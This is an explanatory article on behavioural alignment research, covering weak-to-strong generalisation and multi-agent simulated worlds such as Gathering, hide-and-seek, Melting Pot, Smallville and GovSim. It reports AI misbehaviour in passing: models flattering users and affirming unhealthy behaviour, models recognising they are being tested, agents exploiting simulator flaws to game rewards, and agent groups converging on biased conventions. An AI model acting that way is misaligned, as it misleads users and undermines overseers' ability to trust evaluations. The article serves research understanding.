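# Simulated agent worlds and weak-to-strong generalisation as alignment experiments

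## Alignment experiments that watch what systems do

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Two lines of research try to learn about it through behavioural studies, which draw conclusions from a system's outputs and actions rather than its internal workings. In one, researchers put many AI agents into a simulated world, an artificial environment with its own rules, and record how the agents act on each other and on the resources they share. In the other, researchers train a capable model on labels from a less capable one, or on easy problems only, and measure how much of the capable model's ability appears. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a model outperforms the weaker model that supervised it.

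Most alignment research currently studies whether systems behave as intended. A common definition of alignment also covers a system's goals and values, but the field has left these for later, partly for lack of an alternative. Scientists have little understanding of what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

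### Models, training and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine its output. Training sets the weights automatically, by running examples through the network and adjusting the weights a little each time the output misses its target.

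Developers train in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes in order. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of information and is awkward to use: the base version of GPT-4 generates text well but does not readily follow instructions, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out. (Their paper, from the company OpenAI, started the second of the two lines of research.)

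Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest form, each example has a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. A film review might be labelled "positive", for example, or a chess position labelled with the best move. The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels. Training adjusts the model's weights towards wrong labels as strongly as towards right ones, so the results depend heavily on how accurate the supervisor is.

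Few questions put to a chat assistant have a single right answer that someone could write down in advance, so developers also train it on human preferences. People compare several replies to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people prefer. The assistant then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model predicts approval, which tracks quality only when people can judge quality. One familiar result is that a chatbot can learn to pander to users' opinions.

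An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment. Today it is usually a language model with tools and memory. Software called scaffolding passes the model's output to a web browser or file system and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next action. Evidence about the model does not automatically apply to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* states that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models running as chatbots.

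### Work that people cannot fully check

Training on human feedback works well when the people giving it can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when those people cannot. Suppose an assistant more capable than any person writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Their labels would be guesses on the points that matter most for alignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses almost the same example, millions of lines of code that people cannot parse, but presents it as a less distant prospect.

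Checking already lags in ordinary software work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. The share of pull requests that the company attributed to AI rose from near zero to about 90%, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

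The rate at which the company undid merged changes stayed flat over the same period, as did the number of later fixes, so the study contains no sign that the code got worse. That is some reassurance, but a team only undoes a change when somebody notices a fault. The company was also unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limits on their use, and results at other firms may differ. More important for alignment, these reviewers were short of time, and nothing suggests that they couldn't understand the code. In the million-line scenario, reviewers would lack both time and understanding, and hiring more of them would not fix the lack of understanding.

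One response is to have AI do the checking too. Leading developers increasingly do this internally, including for safety evaluations, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

Other agents create a different difficulty. A self-driving car may learn to drive safely among human drivers and still be unsafe on a street full of other self-driving cars, which may not behave as people do. This example comes from the same agenda, according to which such failures tend to emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. Agents built on language models now trade, post and negotiate for users with different interests, but their developers do not currently train them to deal strategically with competing or hostile agents.

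Standard tests reveal little about how agents behave in long deployments. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares most agent evaluations to exams, in which an agent does one task in a clean environment and gets a score within minutes or hours. A customer-service fleet or a research assistant runs alongside agents whose behaviour its operator does not control, for weeks or months without a break, so small biases have time to compound. Constant human supervision would catch some of these problems, but it would slow the system to human speed, which operators deploy agents largely to avoid.

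In both cases, people want evidence before the conditions arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Experiments on today's systems could provide some early evidence, but it is indirect, and most of the argument about these experiments is over how indirect it is.

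### Latent capability and elicitation

Burns and colleagues offer the intuition that a model that can write complicated code probably also represents, somewhere in its network, whether the code does what the user asked for. This is reasonable, because writing a working program requires the network to carry information about both what the request demands and what the code does, and comparing the two seems a small further step. But the model's answers may not reveal the result of that comparison. Pretraining rewarded the model for continuing text plausibly, and training on preferences rewarded it for replies that people liked. A person who cannot find the flaw in a program will like a confident "this does what you asked" as much as an honest warning.

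A model has a latent capability when it can do a task, or contains information that could produce the right answer, but its ordinary outputs do not show this. Elicitation is getting a model to show a capability it already has, by prompting or training.

Much of the hope behind weak-to-strong research rests on the difference between eliciting a skill and teaching it. To elicit a skill the stronger model already has, a weak supervisor may need to give only a rough indication of which skill is wanted, which is what people will be able to give systems more capable than they are. The project would look hopeless if the supervisor had to teach the skill, because it would need to have that skill itself.

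The difficulty of elicitation varies a good deal. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with a prompt containing five worked examples. The prompt did poorly at most model sizes, but for the largest models it was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so the skill was easy to elicit there. Some of those tasks had probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form, which would make them easy cases.

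*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also supports the elicitation picture. It combines a theoretical analysis with tests on hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of language models saved at different points in their training. Weak-to-strong generalisation was absent at first and emerged through a distinct transition as pretraining progressed. One would expect this if weak labels draw out something the model already learned in pretraining, but not if the model learned it from the labels.

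Elicitation matters for ordinary safety testing too. When a tester fails to get some behaviour out of a model, the model may lack the capability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. A model may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than an evaluation finds. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed excessive flattery in its model GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users.

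### Three ways to get evidence

Researchers can observe the messages and actions of many interacting agents and what happens to the population as a whole, but they can only infer that similar dynamics would arise among deployed agents, and for the same reasons. Akkil and colleagues, for example, found that agents running on the same model behaved differently in a mixed population than in one made up only of that model, and concluded that an agent's alignment depends partly on which other agents it interacts with. If that holds outside their simulation, testing an agent alone cannot establish how it will behave in deployment. The wording of such results also needs care. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents multi-agent simulation as a scientific instrument for the social sciences, and calls for critical examination of any claim that borrows a concept such as collective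 intelligence from human settings. A log can show that agents cast votes and that a rule changed afterwards, but calling this "governance" is an interpretation.

Researchers can also train a model under weak or easy supervision and score it against correct answers. They often measure the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's best score the training closes, as a share of the whole gap. They must infer that the result would be similar if a person supervised the model on tasks for which nobody has the correct answers.

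Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the values its network computes on the way to an output. They can do this with tools such as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from those values. They observe that some information is present, but they must infer that the pattern means what they think it means and that the model uses it.

Researchers have not settled which of these methods is best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says it is unclear how much practical value the close study of internal mechanisms adds over simpler methods, and expresses similar doubt about whether behavioural research into the "psychology" of models can give very strong assurances. A growing problem for behavioural work is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, saw so many explicit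 signs of this awareness in a Claude 4.6 model that the organisation declined to treat its results as reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers also combine the methods, as Burns and colleagues did when they used probes to find out how weak labels had affected a model.

### Present-day stand-ins for future situations

Simulated worlds and weak-to-strong training are quite different methods, but in both, researchers build an analogue they can study today that shares the features they believe matter with a future situation. In weak-to-strong training, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for a system more capable than people. In a simulated world, a few agents in an artificial town stand in for the many that will meet on the internet or in a market. Researchers who examine internal states can work directly on the model whose alignment is in question. Those who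 use the other two methods study a substitute, so the value of their results depends on how closely it resembles the future situation.

Burns and colleagues chose an analogue because the alternatives had stalled. Earlier work had either tackled the problem of supervising more capable systems directly, mostly in theory and on toy problems, or had studied people supervising the models of the day, who did not yet face that problem. Their set-up keeps the gap in ability between supervisor and student but uses a weaker model in place of the human supervisor.

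Engineers can learn a lot about a large wing by testing a small one in a wind tunnel, because they know from fluid dynamics which quantities have to match. Alignment researchers have no such theory, and nobody yet knows how systems more capable than people will be built, so they have to argue feature by feature that an experiment resembles the real case. Akkil and colleagues tie many of their agents' tools to places, so that an agent can vote only at the town hall, because, they argue, an agent's options also depend on where it is in real deployments. They feed in live news and weather for a similar reason. The feeds add realism but reduce control, since the outcome of a long run that responds to outside events can't be traced cleanly to one cause inside the simulation. Researchers can switch the feeds off to regain control, but they then lose some realism.

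Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their weak-to-strong experiments differ from the future problem of humans supervising superhuman models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say and could simply reproduce a human supervisor's errors, whereas small models' errors are rather hard for today's large models to copy. Second, the pretraining data of today's models included human-level work on many of the test tasks, while future models' training data may contain no examples of the superhuman abilities people want to draw out. Both differences could make current results look too good.

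Results from an analogue experiment can fail to carry over even to fairly similar systems. Anthropic set nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on better methods of weak-to-strong training, with two small, openly available models as supervisor and student. The best method closed 97% of the performance gap on chat tasks, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic then applied that method to Claude Sonnet 4 on the systems it uses for its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company attributes this to the limits of an early trial that tested only one method and used simple scoring, and it may well be right. Still, the result did not carry over from a small model to one already on the market, a much smaller step than the one from today's models to systems that people can no longer check.

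## What a simulated world of interacting agents is

A simulated world has a shared state, rules that change the state, and agents that each observe part of it and act on it. A small example is Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built it to study conflict over scarce resources in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The state is the positions of the agents and the apples. The rules are a program that computes the next state from the current one and both agents' actions. For example, an apple disappears when an agent takes it and grows back after a set number of frames. Each agent observes only the part of the grid around it, mostly ahead, and chooses among eight actions, which include stepping, turning and firing a beam. It receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

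Mathematicians call this a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, an observation function that gives each agent its partial view, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function r for each agent. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training pushes agent i towards policies with a high long-term payoff:

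V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + … ]

Here E is the average over chance events, r_i(t) is the agent's reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The next state and the rewards depend on what all the agents do, so when one agent changes its policy, the others in effect face a new environment, even though the rules haven't changed.

Experiments also need memory and a log. Memory lets an agent's choices depend on what happened earlier. In worlds built on language models, it is usually a store of text outside the model. The log records actions, messages and changes of state. Researchers draw their conclusions from the log, so they can't study anything it leaves out.

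Like a simulated world, a single-agent benchmark may have a state, rules and tools, but no other agents act in it. In multi-agent debate, several models exchange arguments about one question before settling on an answer, which the researcher scores. The models influence each other, but they have no resources to share, use up or take from one another. A live network of deployed agents has plenty of shared state and real consequences, but researchers can't set its rules, see the whole log or rerun the same week with one thing changed. Simulated worlds are built so that researchers can do all three.

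### Social dilemmas played out over time

Researchers trained the agents in the earlier worlds with reinforcement learning from scratch, starting from random weights instead of a pretrained model and using rewards from the game. Leibo and colleagues wanted to know when such agents would cooperate.

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, yet each has some reason not to. In the textbook version, two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. R is the payoff to each when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a dilemma when four conditions hold:

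- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Three classic games meet these conditions for different reasons. A positive number in the last two columns means that the motive is present.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
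|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Gathering, an agent hit twice by the beam is removed from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. The game has no explicit action for defecting, so Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often agents fired. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer.

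To test whether this was a dilemma in the textbook sense, the researchers treated agents trained in the peaceful settings as cooperators and those trained in the harsh settings as defectors. They played these agents against each other in every pairing and averaged the rewards to estimate R, S, T and P. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma when payoffs estimated this way satisfy the four conditions. Most of the Gathering settings that qualified were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

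Some settings of a second game, Wolfpack, did too. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. The two games look alike on the payoff table, but when the researchers gave the agents larger networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone, so in each game the larger networks learned more of the harder behaviour. These networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so the results are little guide to whether a modern system would defect more or less. They show that knowing the incentives is not enough to predict whether more capable agents will cooperate more.

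Researchers still build worlds of this type. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster suite of them and checks each one with a Schelling diagram. The diagram shows how an agent's reward for cooperating or defecting depends on how many others cooperate.

### Strategies the designers did not foresee

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated agents playing hide-and-seek. The researchers had much less idea what to expect than the Gathering researchers, who knew in advance what aggression would look like. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, and nobody scored during that time. After that, each hider earned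 +1 at every step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Agents earned nothing for moving a box or ramp.

At first the hiders only ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building the shelter. The researchers expected the contest to end there.

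After about 380 million total games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then riding the box across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it took the box along. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything. Each new strategy changed the problem for the other team, and Baker and colleagues call such a self-generated series of problems an autocurriculum.

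"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" lists box surfing among the unwanted behaviours that came from small inaccuracies in the environment's design, along with hiders fleeing the play area behind a shield of boxes. The seekers were maximising exactly the reward they had been given, in a way nobody had intended. Competitive worlds are useful for alignment research because the opponents keep searching for gaps in the rules long after the designers have stopped looking. The same search can exploit flaws in the simulator, so a surprising result may reflect one of those flaws.

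The names given to such strategies can make agents seem to have learned more than they have. Baker and colleagues tested the trained agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. Training in hide-and-seek helped somewhat on three. On a task of building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had practised fort-building over hundreds of millions of games learned slightly more slowly than agents with no prior training, and reached the same final score. The researchers suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused.

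### Scoring agents among strangers

Agents in Gathering and hide-and-seek trained with the same agents they would later play with. Deployed agents will often meet agents they did not train with, and *Melting Pot*, a test suite from DeepMind, measures how well they perform when they do. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose maker cannot know in advance whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

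The suite separates the physical world, called the substrate, from the other agents in it, called the background population. Each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the substrate without a time limit, but they never meet the background population before the test and cannot learn during it. The original release had about 85 scenarios built on 21 substrates, with two to sixteen players.

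In "resident" scenarios the focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of doing things holds up when a few outsiders are present. In "visitor" scenarios they are the minority and need to pick up local conventions. A universalisation test fills the whole world with copies of one agent to see what happens if everyone behaves like that. The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents alone. It is usually scaled between the score of an agent acting at random and that of an agent trained specifically for the scenario.

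Agents that scored well in training often did poorly with unfamiliar agents. The researchers trained some agents on the group's average reward instead of their own. In two coordination games, these "prosocial" agents scored about as well as the selfish versions in training, but close to random in the test scenarios, because they had trained only with cooperators and had no defence against anyone else. In Clean Up, however, where the berries stop growing unless some agents clean a river for no reward, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

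Whether those prosocial agents count as failures depends on whose welfare the score includes. On average, the background population earned more alongside them than alongside the selfish agents. The main score excludes these earnings, and Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring them separately as a rough indication of how trained agents might affect the people around them.

### Worlds run on language models

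Unlike agents trained from scratch, which know only what the reward has taught them, a language model already knows a great deal about shops, neighbours and elections. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used one to populate a small town called Smallville. The town had 25 agents running on GPT-3.5, each starting with a one-paragraph description of a character's job, habits and relationships. A server tracked every agent's location and current action, along with the state of every object, and sent each agent a description of whatever was in view. If an agent said it was making espresso, for example, the language model was asked what should happen to the coffee machine, and the server changed the machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee".

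Two days in the town produced far more text than the model could process at once. The study's main contribution was an architecture for choosing what to give the model.

Everything an agent perceives or does goes into its memory stream, a list of short, dated sentences. When the agent has to act, the program scores every memory and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as fit. The score has three components:

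score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory, so after a day it is down to about 89%. The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is first stored. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The program rescales all three scores from 0 to 1 and weights them equally.

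Agents could not answer some questions well from raw memories alone. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, the character Klaus named a dormitory neighbour he only saw in passing, because that neighbour appeared most often in his memories. Reflection addresses this by adding general conclusions to the memory stream. It starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions they could answer. The program retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, with pointers to the evidence. After reflection, Klaus named Maria, who shared his interest in research.

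Planning keeps behaviour consistent over hours. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, because lunch was a plausible answer each time the model was asked what he was doing. With planning, the model sketches the day in five to eight parts, then breaks these down into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step it also decides whether to change the plan in response to what the agent has just seen.

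Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end of the two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and the researchers traced each agent's knowledge to a conversation in the log. Twelve had been invited and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The simulation cost thousands of dollars and was run only once, so we can't tell from these results how much another run would have differed.

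In a separate test, 100 people ranked the agents' interview answers by believability. They ranked answers from the full architecture highest, and believability fell with each component the researchers removed. The full architecture also ranked above crowdworkers who wrote answers as the same characters, although the researchers did not claim that the crowdworkers' answers were the best a person could give.

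Hiders in hide-and-seek needed 25 million games to learn to block a doorway with a box, while the agents in Smallville issued invitations and decorated a café without any training there. Pretraining gave the Smallville agents language, common sense and a stock of social routines, and researchers could set their goals in a sentence instead of designing a reward. But pretraining also makes it hard to tell where a behaviour came from. Agents trained from scratch must have developed their strategies through the rewards, the rules and the other agents, whereas an agent that throws a party may have learned most of that behaviour from the thousands of parties in its training data. Pretraining can also introduce errors. One Smallville agent described her neighbour Adam Smith, who only shared the economist's name, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

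*Agentic Large Language Models* still teaches this design, and Concordia, Google DeepMind's software library for building such worlds, uses a similar method of retrieving memories. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia's current version, in which a Game Master runs the world, as in a tabletop role-playing game. In the loop that *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes, an agent states in English what it is trying to do. The Game Master translates this into effects on the world, updates the world's variables and clock, and sends each agent a new observation, also in English.

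Both the agents and the Game Master are built from interchangeable components, such as a memory or a planning module. If agents keep failing at a negotiation, a researcher can replace only the planning module and see whether they still fail. A Game Master that is mostly a language model can handle actions nobody anticipated, but the model's own tendencies then affect how the simulated world works. The Game Master can also be tied closely to hard-coded rules. Emergence World is closer to this second design, since its software enforces the link between tools and places regardless of what an agent claims.

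Some researchers want much less control. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that predefined tasks in closed environments cannot capture how societies change, and that researchers should embrace unpredictability. They are probably right about societies, but causes would be even harder to trace in a world where everything evolves together than in one with live news feeds.

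### Stand-ins for people and subjects of study

Vezhnevets and colleagues sort the users of these platforms by what they want. A dramatist wants a good story. A simulationist wants a model of real social life and uses agents as stand-ins for people. An evaluationist wants to know how AI systems perform, so the agents are the subject of the study.

Concordia supports both kinds of research. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses agents as stand-ins for people, placing them in scenes with the constraints of a laboratory experiment to study theories of how attitudes change. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) study the agents themselves. They report on a contest that tested how well agents' strategies carried over to unfamiliar social situations, much as *Melting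 Pot* did for agents trained from scratch.

The two uses are easy to confuse because both produce similar logs, full of characters with names and jobs. Isabella's party shows why they need to be kept apart. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for it, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She rarely said no, even though the ideas had little to do with her character's interests. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

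Agents built on this model, in this set-up, tended to go along with each other's suggestions, and the interests they described shifted as a result. This is a real but modest finding about AI agents. It would be useful to someone planning to let such agents negotiate for users, who could test it by running the town again several times, with other models and with suggestions that an agent should refuse.

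The same log provides almost no evidence about people, such as whether residents of small communities take on their neighbours' tastes. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, made the agents so agreeable. If so, the agents in Smallville would have behaved this way whether or not human neighbours influence each other, which only data on human neighbours could show.

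*Agent Societies & Simulation*, an online survey of the field, asks whether such worlds model human behaviour or only language models' representation of it. This doubt is serious for studies that use agents as stand-ins for people, but much less so for studies of the agents themselves, which have their own problems of validity. The survey also criticises most simulations for running every agent on the same model, which makes the population implausibly uniform. In a study of deployed AI agents, that uniformity may be realistic, since many of them run on the same few models.

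## Controlled experiments on groups of language-model agents

Park and colleagues ran Smallville only once. In a controlled experiment, researchers run the world several times with and without a single change. This is practical only in small worlds, and the best-known of these are much simpler than Smallville. In one, five agents fish in a lake, and in another, agents try to pick the same letter as a stranger.

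Several teams running these experiments conclude that agents that behave well alone do not necessarily behave well as a group. The evidence is strong for some versions of this claim and limited for others.

### A lake that five agents can empty

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a platform on which five agents running on the same model share a natural resource. In the fishery version, the lake supports up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch. The program carries out the five catches at once and makes them public, and the agents then talk. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run counts as a survival if the stock lasts 12 months.

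If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, so they can fish at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, they catch 60 in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. They catch another 60 in the second month, and the remaining 20 double to 40. A third catch at the same rate would need 60 tons, so the agents empty the lake and the fishery collapses.

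A group can take at most half of the stock each month without shrinking it, so agents that take too much early must cut back further later. After one month at 12 tons each, going back to 10 would not be enough, because the stock would fall from 80 tons to 60 to 20 and then run out. The agents would have to drop to 8 tons each to hold it at 80, or to 6 tons each for a month to get back to 100. Over a year, even a selfish agent gets more if the group holds back. Agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each on average, while 12 months at 10 tons give each agent 120.

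Piatti and colleagues also simulated a pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic, and ran each model five times in each of the three worlds. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while the weaker models usually used up the resource in the first month.

All of these models are long out of date, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between conditions remain more useful. When the researchers removed the monthly conversation from runs with the four best models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In another test, they added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues credit "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if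 everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models could not work out for themselves, so the number may have helped as much as the moral reasoning.

A third test gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a norm, then added a selfish newcomer. The number of runs that survived fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. The catch also became much less equal, with the equality score falling from 94 to 72 out of 100. This is better evidence that the newcomer did some damage.

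When the GovSim researchers asked models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. This result counts against the common reading of GovSim as a case of good individuals forming a bad group. Conversation in the group seems to have corrected some of the individual errors.

Other researchers have since reused the platform. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) re-examined the original experiments, and other groups have studied sanctions, reputation and elected leaders as ways to sustain cooperation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is about agents that govern a GovSim commons through their own rules. Across the 2024 models, skill at choosing a sustainable harvest alone correlated closely with survival in the group, so today's much more capable models are probably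 less likely to ruin the plain fishery. This is an extrapolation, and it does not cover how they would treat a greedy neighbour.

### Conventions and where they come from

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game in which no answer is better than any other. Skill therefore matters much less than in a simulated fishery, which can fail because its agents are bad at arithmetic. The game has 24 agents, all running on the same model. Two agents drawn at random each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five meetings, and its prompt does not mention the wider population.

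With ten letters on the list, every group eventually settled on a single letter, although the rules did not reward group-wide agreement. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus.

The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. They first had single agents with empty memories choose thousands of times, and the agents chose each letter about equally often. They then ran 40 groups for each model. Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always played the other one, to test how firmly the group held to its choice.

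| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

For the three Llama models, agents had no detectable preference individually but a very strong one as a group. The Claude result is weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

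The researchers traced Llama 3.1's preference for M to choices made at the third meeting by agents that had failed twice. After the first meeting, agents nearly always repeated their letter if they had succeeded and switched if they had failed, which favoured neither Q nor M. After two failures, however, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, 56% of choices at the third meeting were M. Agents then encountered M more often, matched on it more often and repeated it, until the whole group used it.

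So the individual agents were biased, but only in how they responded to certain histories. The usual test could not reveal this because it starts with an empty memory. A tester could have found the bias by giving a single agent the right two-meeting history.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. One agent in 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups left Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a two-thirds majority was committed to Q. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, but the language-model results do not support any single threshold.

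*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify an individual bias, introduce a new one or override the model's preference, and that group size has a non-linear effect. Above a critical size, a mathematical model can predict the outcomes. Results from a test on ten agents may therefore not hold for a thousand.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged in the naming game. They argue that its update rule favours a word once it has produced a match, which makes later agreement trivial. They also suspect that the models' training data covered such games and that the models were reproducing the known result. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and recognised repeating a successful choice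 as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

The three researchers replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they questioned took the game to be between two players. The models recommended sticking with the first successful letter, which would hinder agreement in a population because different pairs start with different letters. Agents reciting a known outcome also would not give way to a committed minority.

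The reply is convincing about bias but less so about convergence. Training on the literature about coordination games might well lead a model towards agreement, but that literature does not explain a preference for M. The preference for particular names also appeared when the names were random strings of letters and digits. In any case, the study is about the agents themselves and does not use them as stand-ins for people, so a drift towards a shared convention among deployed agents would be real even if something in their training data caused it.

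### Conformity and tipping points

The naming game rewards agents for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed this reward in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave 50 agents a pair of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees which opinion each of the others supports and chooses one to support. It has no memory, even of its own last answer, and no agent offers arguments. The researchers tested nine models, including small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on 100 pairs of opinions.

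Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m is 1 when everyone supports A and −1 when everyone supports B. For almost all models and pairs, one rule closely fitted the probability that an agent adopts A:

P(A) = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

If the whole group applies the rule, the expected new value of m is tanh[β(m + h)], where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h is their bias, positive if they lean towards A. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

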